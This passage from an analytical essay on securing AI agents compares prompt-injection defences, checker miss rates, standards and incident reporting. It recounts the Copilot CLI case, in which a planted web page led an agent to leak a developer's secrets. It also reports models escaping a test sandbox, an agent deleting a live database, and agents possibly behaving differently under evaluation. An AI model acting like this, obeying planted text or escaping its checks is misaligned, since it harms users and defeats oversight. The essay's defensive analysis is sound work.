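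*Trident* tries to make replanning safe by measuring how much the planner learns from untrusted text. The planner can ask the reader only questions with a fixed set of answers, and each answer uses up part of a budget:

```
cost of an answer with k possible values = log2(k) bits
courses of action open to an attacker   <= 2^(total budget in bits)
```

Asking whether the caterer's email contains an invoice uses one bit of the total budget, and asking which of three known suppliers sent it uses 1.58 bits. The budget also covers signals such as a refused action, which can reveal information about the text to the planner.

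The bound is weaker than it sounds, because a typical ReplanInject run used at least 24 bits or so. That leaves nearly 17 million possible courses of action, and a single bit is enough to choose a harmful one if the policy permits it. The budgets were also set too high to stop anything in the main experiments. Most of the protection came from approvals, hiding the text from the planner, and a policy that a third model writes before anyone opens the email. For the caterer, that policy allows one payment of up to $5,000, to an account in the company's own supplier records, so an email announcing new bank details can't change where the money goes.

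Trident asked for about one approval per attacked ReplanInject run. No attack on that benchmark succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. That assumption is optimistic, because testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. If users behaved like those testers, the success rate would be close to the 3 to 5 per cent that Trident recorded across four models when every request was approved.

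### The Rule of Two

Companies that don't want to redesign their agents can use a simpler check. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it has to run under human supervision or some other reliable check. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third property also includes changing things, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

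A coding agent that works on a company's private code, reads bug reports from strangers and uploads its changes has all three properties. Meta's example of an internal coding agent removes untrusted input by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. That could work for a company's own code, but most projects also use outside packages, and the agent will read their documentation and comments. It is easier to block the agent's network access and require approval for uploads. The agent still changes files in its workspace, so the rule makes sense only if "change something" means a change that matters outside the sandbox.

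The agent with the complaints report can't do its task without reading untrustworthy input, which includes customers' details, so it has to give up the third property, for instance by sending the report only to the manager. An agent that answers customers by itself can't give up any of the three. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

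An agent can also change which two it has during a session. It might research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its connection before opening any company files. An instruction planted on a web page would still be in its context, but the agent could not send the files out. The reverse order is unsafe, because the files would be in the context when the agent went online.

PocketOS's agent probably complied with the rule. It had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but nobody has reported that it read anything from an attacker. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, so a company that adopted it as its only safeguard would still be exposed to the accidents described earlier.

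### Configuration, and harm inside the boundary

People have to write these limits and keep them current. The CaMeL paper lists this as a weakness of its design, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he has trouble with such policies. Maiti notes that a list of permitted destinations needs regular updates because large services keep changing their network addresses. The work may be lighter than this suggests, though. Replacing *Trident*'s handwritten top-level policies with generic ones lowered completion under attack on ReplanInject only from 54.2 to 52.5 per cent, with slightly more approvals.

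Strict limits can also backfire. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work push people towards tools with less oversight. Many coding agents let users loosen the controls within the same product, for example by switching off the sandbox.

Harm can still occur inside a boundary that holds. A sandboxed agent can wreck the project it is working on. An agent can send data out through an approved website if an attacker can receive uploads there, and PromptArmor, a security vendor, says the preset list of domains for Codex's cloud version still includes such sites. A planted email can still distort the complaints report.

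### Whether the costs will last

The argument that the lost usefulness is an engineering problem rests on how quickly the loss has shrunk. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, found that it reduced success by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A better planner anticipates more of what it might find. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so these figures leave out legitimate actions that a policy would have blocked.

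*Trident* reports that in a sample of 48 failed runs, only one failed because the agent needed text that the design kept hidden. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the reader answered wrongly or the planner stopped early. Better models should make fewer of these errors. But isolation may also have caused some of the 27 failures, since a planner that could read the email might have chosen correctly.

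Others regard the loss as necessary for the protection. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". On this view, an agent able to do whatever a text requires would also be able to follow any instructions an attacker put there.

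Like CaMeL, FIDES labels data and hides untrusted text from its planner. Without user approvals, it completed at most about 5 per cent of attacked ReplanInject tasks. With them, it did better than Trident when both used Sonnet 4.5. But with approvals on, its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90 per cent of runs, and after that only the user's review could stop an attack.

Designs that replan without reading the results of their steps can instead miss gaps in their plans. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system whose planner learns only that a step has failed. The system solved 8 of 14 tasks with each of two models. In a task about customer complaints, its first plan left out some of the sources, but every step reported success, so it never made a second plan.

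The two sides are partly describing different tasks. With Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed about 90 per cent of attacked runs on 27 of the 45 ReplanInject tasks. Most of those 27 name the action in the request, and the remaining failures there look like an engineering problem. On the other 18, where the right actions depend on content the agent reads, Trident completed between 22 and 41 per cent, depending on the model. Better models will probably raise that figure, but a planted request may still look exactly like a real one.

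Users can often avoid the hardest cases by giving more specific instructions. "Do what Jane's email says" lets whoever wrote the email decide everything, whereas "Pay the caterer's invoice in Jane's email" lets them decide only the amount and the account, which the company can check against its own records.

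## Whether the safeguards are immature, and why

Companies could limit their agents more strictly than most now do, but six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US doubt that the field as a whole is ready. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, says that gaps in security tools and "the immaturity of relevant standards" make agents riskier. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Some companies already go beyond these limits. Garner Health, for instance, has connected Claude Code to its customer records.

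### Criteria for maturity

Calling a safeguard "immature" is more useful if people can check the claim, because the word may otherwise just mean that the safeguard is new. Six criteria make it possible to check.

- **Known failure rates.** Somebody has measured how often the safeguard fails on cases like the ones it will meet at work.
- **Safe defaults.** A customer who changes no settings gets the protected version.
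- **Independent testing.** People with no stake in the product test it and publish what they find.
- **Shared standards.** Vendors and customers agree on what a product must do, in enough detail that a product can fail.
- **Incident reporting.** Organisations report accidents where others can learn from them.
- **Agreed responsibility.** The vendor and the customer know in advance which of them has to prevent what.

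Conventional software security meets most of these. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) describes an ordinary programming flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. The flaw has a public reference number, a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, a note that nobody is known to have exploited it, and an official fix. Cloud companies also publish how they split security work with customers. The provider secures the servers, and the customer looks after its own accounts, data and settings.

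Mature fields still have plenty of accidents, and people in them often ignore good practice, as with the cloud accounts that used 1 per cent of their permissions. Nobody can give an overall failure rate for web security either. But when a conventional control fails, engineers can usually find and correct the faulty line or setting, which they can't do with a model's misjudgement.

### Failure rates, defaults and tests

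Anthropic and OpenAI have published miss rates for their permission checkers, but they chose the test cases themselves. Academic researchers found several times as many misses when requests didn't state the limits. A company could reasonably expect its own miss rate to fall between these results, which is too wide a range for planning.

Defaults vary, even within one product. Codex's sandbox is a safe default on a programmer's laptop, but its cloud version can connect to a company's private network through a tool called Tailscale. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, quotes Tailscale's warning that by default "Codex could reach nearly everything" on that network. Tailscale advises customers to give the agent its own identity and write rules for it, but customers who skip this step keep the unsafe default.

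Independent testing is the field's strongest area. AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and several university groups have tested commercial agents and published unflattering results. However, each group uses its own test cases and scoring, and two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders.

For most agents, customers depend on what the developer discloses. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, documented 30 agents and found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. The two leading vendors have since disclosed more by publishing miss rates for auto mode and Auto-review.

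### Standards and guidance

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The work on identity began with basic questions from Booth and colleagues about how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a company might identify them. In August, Fisher wrote that NIST still planned to release its guidance and an online hub. Booth's October post on design tenets is the project's next step.

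The vocabulary isn't settled either. On 9 November NIST published a draft of the 2026 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards a common language. NIST has already finished its guidelines for an older problem, the theft of access tokens.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks, has moved faster. The first risk in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker uses untrusted content to change the agent's goal. The list is a useful catalogue, but a product can't pass or fail it. In *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Trent (2026) sets out to translate each risk into controls, warning signs and checkpoints, because teams can't implement a list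 of risks directly.

OWASP also publishes a broader list for all applications built on language models. In the August edition, "excessive agency", which means giving the model too many tools, permissions or decisions, rose from sixth place to third (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). In September OWASP (2026) introduced an Agent Control Standard, which is probably too new to tell how widely vendors will adopt it. OWASP's guide for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, covers both design and testing.

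A standard written quickly could also be flawed. Siu and colleagues warn that AI security standards are being drafted around the existing definition of agent security, which depends on whether an action looks harmful instead of whether anyone authorised it. A product could meet such a standard and still allow the unauthorised deletion of a colleague's files.

The lack of agent-specific standards also doesn't fully excuse immature safeguards. Fisher points out that companies can already issue short-lived credentials for a narrow task using established standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. The accounts and keys companies give their agents often don't follow even these existing standards.

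### Reporting what went wrong

In October NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also define a near miss as a case in which an agent's conduct created a foreseeable risk of an incident but didn't cause one. Near misses are useful to study because they are presumably far more common than disasters and can expose the same weaknesses.

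The definition of an incident leaves a large gap in any full count because it covers only actions that nobody instructed, and an attacker's planted text counts as an instruction. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, but data theft through a planted email would not, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies have left a common severity score to future work. They wrote mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, not for the companies that use them.

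In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Under the practices, organisations should coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for their reports, but everything in the document is voluntary, so a victim can't insist on either.

Since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This requirement was not designed for agents, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

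Poor reporting makes it hard to assess even the best-known risk, prompt injection. Coker reports that it would not have made OWASP's top ten if risks had been ranked by recorded incidents alone, yet practitioners put it first. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims never noticed. Counts of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations, but companies rarely have a reason to publish them.

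### Who is responsible: the Copilot CLI case

In early October 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported that a web page could make GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, leak a developer's secrets. According to Heaton, the agent was in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without asking. In Adversa's test, a file of the kind that holds live passwords and keys reached the attacker's server within 28 seconds, and nothing on the screen showed this.

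GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. Its position, which Heaton cites from the news site The Register, is that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content.

This view has some merit, since the user had turned off the prompts that might have stopped the leak, and no vendor can vouch for every page on the web. Since September, GitHub has also let business customers' administrators list files that the CLI must not use as context, according to its *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). Listing the file of passwords might have prevented the leak, though Adversa isn't known to have tested that. Customers on other plans don't have the feature.

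The problem with GitHub's position is that it makes users responsible for something they can't see. Reading web pages is a normal part of programming, and a person can't tell from an address whether the page contains a planted instruction. The result also depended on the model. One model carried out the attack in half of Adversa's attempts, and two others refused. On the "Auto" setting, GitHub's software picks the model, and Adversa says the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one it is.

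GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have differed before in what they treat as a vulnerability. In 2025 a researcher showed that Copilot Chat could leak private code and secrets. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity and that GitHub fixed it. The fix was to switch off a feature, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). The same month, Microsoft told the security company Tenable that another Copilot Chat problem was not a vulnerability, because the behaviour was intended for folders that users have marked as trusted. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that less than three weeks later, after Tenable had reproduced the problem again, Microsoft said it was passing the data to its engineers.

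It may be that the vendor accepts responsibility for a problem when it can block a particular route in its own code, and assigns it to the user when the fault lies in how the model interpreted its input. A handful of cases can't establish this pattern, but if it holds, the vendor leaves prompt injection, the problem that code is worst at fixing, mostly to users.

In a 7 October post on GitHub's blog, *Secret protection must scale with software*, Havens (2026) argued that tools that help developers write more software should also do more of the work of protecting it. That position is hard to reconcile with the refusal, though the post wasn't a reply to Adversa.

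The law may settle part of this. The UK's data protection regulator ran a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November, on how businesses control their agents. As Heaton reads the law, a business is already responsible for what its agents do with personal data. That would establish its responsibility to its customers, but not whether it could recover anything from the vendor.

### The argument that the safeguards are immature

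A field can fail several of these criteria and still be safe enough to use. The case that agents' safeguards are too immature for high-stakes work without supervision needs a further argument, which has four premises:

1. An unsupervised agent is only as safe as the safeguards that act without a person.
2. Each kind of safeguard fails at a rate that matters for high-stakes actions, or at a rate that nobody knows.
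3. Safeguards used together may fail together.
4. No accepted test shows when the remaining risk is low enough.

#### Whether a person would do better

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it is misleading because human supervision wouldn't make the agent much safer for many users. Anthropic's checker caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, so the argument is not a good reason for companies to go back to approving every action.

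The comparison doesn't help with the most serious actions, though, because the alternative there is rarely a person approving requests inattentively. A company deciding whether to let an agent change suppliers' bank details, for example, can have two accountants do it instead. The premise also leaves out people who make an agent's work safer without supervising it, such as staff who restore a folder in the morning after the agent deleted it overnight.

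#### Whether the failure rates matter

No established field reaches zero risk, so the existence of failures proves little. A miss rate also has to be multiplied by how often the agent tries something dangerous. Suppose an agent attempts a disastrous action in one run out of 10,000, and the checker misses 17 per cent of such attempts:

```
disasters per run = 1/10,000 × 0.17 = about 1 in 59,000

at 20 runs a day:     one disaster in about 8 years
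at 1,000 runs a day:  one disaster in about 2 months
```

A small firm might accept the first figure, but hardly anyone would accept the second, so the objection holds for only some companies. But the rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and without a real one, companies can't tell whether the objection applies to them. The rate can also rise suddenly if an attacker finds a method that works.

The claim that safeguards are immature is weakest for enforced limits, though the software behind them can have flaws. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a test sandbox, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Those models were working on a cybersecurity challenge, so an office agent is much less likely to try this. Even so, NIST, NSA and CISA now advise organisations to expect advanced agents to frequently find and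 exploit misconfigurations.

#### Whether the layers fail together

A second safeguard adds little if it misses the same actions as the first. Anthropic's experiment with testers allows a rough check of whether this happens. The testers blocked 137 (15 per cent) of the 937 commands that the checker blocked, but only six (5 per cent) of the 116 that it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the testers also seem to have found the checker's misses harder to spot.

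The cause of a shared failure is clearer when a request leaves a limit unstated. If neither the agent nor its checker has been told to leave a colleague's files alone, the agent can propose deleting them and the checker can approve. Changing vendors may not help much with weaknesses that their agents share. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports a single flaw in four companies' agents.

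The best reply is that a company can choose layers that have little in common. Instructions, training and permission checkers all depend on a model interpreting much the same text. An off-site backup doesn't depend on a model, so it works equally well whether the request was vague or clear. The premise therefore counts against stacking one model on another, but much less against combining a checker with a sandbox and backups.

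#### Whether any test could be enough

Current tests have known weaknesses. Siu and colleagues note that most benchmarks wipe the agent's memory between tasks, so they can't detect an agent that sees a password in one job and writes it into the code of another. Some agents have passed a security test only because they weren't capable of carrying out the planted task, so a more capable model could fail the same test without being any easier to trick. The six agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

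Rare failures take many runs to rule out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs about 300,000 independent runs without that failure. The large vendors have records of that many runs, but their customers don't.

Defenders of today's safeguards can fairly point out that no security field has a test of this kind. A company that hires people to break into its website learns only about the holes they found. But other fields have substitutes, such as agreed minimum practices and long records of what losses have cost. An insurer can use such records to price cover for van theft, but it has much less to go on when covering an agent that can issue refunds.

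A second, better answer is that when an enforced limit makes a harmful action impossible, nobody has to measure how often the agent would have taken it. For example, a company doesn't need to test whether its agent would email out customers' data if the agent has no way to send anything.

The argument therefore applies to fewer tasks than its conclusion may suggest. It is persuasive when the agent has to be able to do something damaging and irreversible and nobody checks before it acts, but weak for an agent that writes code in a sandbox, with off-site backups and a colleague who reads the pull request.

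### Why they are immature

People who agree that the safeguards are immature give different reasons for it, and the reasons predict different things.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Unsolved technical problems | Failures continue even with clear requests, narrow access and plenty of time and money |
| Requests that leave limits unstated | Failures mostly disappear when the request states the limits |
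| Deployment ahead of engineering | Controls that already existed would have prevented most accidents |
| Commercial pressure | Vendors leave out protections they know how to build when these would cost them sales |
| Lack of data | Safeguards improve quickly once developers can see real failures |

The explanation that requests leave limits unstated has the best experimental support, because Yang and colleagues found that agents and checkers both did far better when requests stated the scope. But it doesn't explain prompt injection, and it fits the PocketOS case poorly, since it was obvious that the live database mattered.

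The PocketOS incident fits the explanation that deployment got ahead of engineering much better, because Railway already delayed deletions made on its website but hadn't extended the delay to its API. Fisher describes the same habit across the industry, where companies give agents shared passwords and long-lived keys although better methods exist. A proper test of this explanation would check how many accidents in a representative set an existing control would have stopped, but current incident reports are too incomplete for that.

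Commercial pressure underlies this explanation more than it competes with it. Fisher writes that early deployments put features and "immediate value over security", and calls this understandable because executives want a return on their spending and companies are under pressure to innovate. GitHub's refusal would fit this account, but it would equally fit a sincere belief that users are responsible for what they ask an agent to read. Anthropic, however, published a 17 per cent miss rate for a product it was trying to sell, which points the other way. If vendors had to pay for leaks and tightened their defaults within months, that would be a sign that they had probably known how to do it all along.

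Limited evidence suggests that more data would improve the safeguards. Anthropic's checker got better at catching attacks, including unfamiliar ones, after Apollo Research supplied examples that had beaten it. Vendors already have a lot of data; Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. The shortage is worse for outside researchers and for customers, who have to decide what to let an agent do. More data also wouldn't give a checker information about a limit that the user never mentioned.

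The remaining causes are technical, and they matter most for prompt injection. Developers have worked on it for years and have strong reasons to solve it, but even the designs that come closest, such as CaMeL, leave agents unable to do many tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that no complete solution is possible when an agent has no way to tell a forged request from a real one.

The failures have several causes, and some will probably take longer to fix than others. Companies can limit what an agent's access tokens allow or move a backup within a week, so accidents like the one at PocketOS should become rarer at companies that make these changes. Writing clearer requests takes longer, because someone has to work out and write down rules that staff have so far learned through habit. An agent that has to act on strangers' emails may stay hard to secure for years, even at a company that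 does everything else well.
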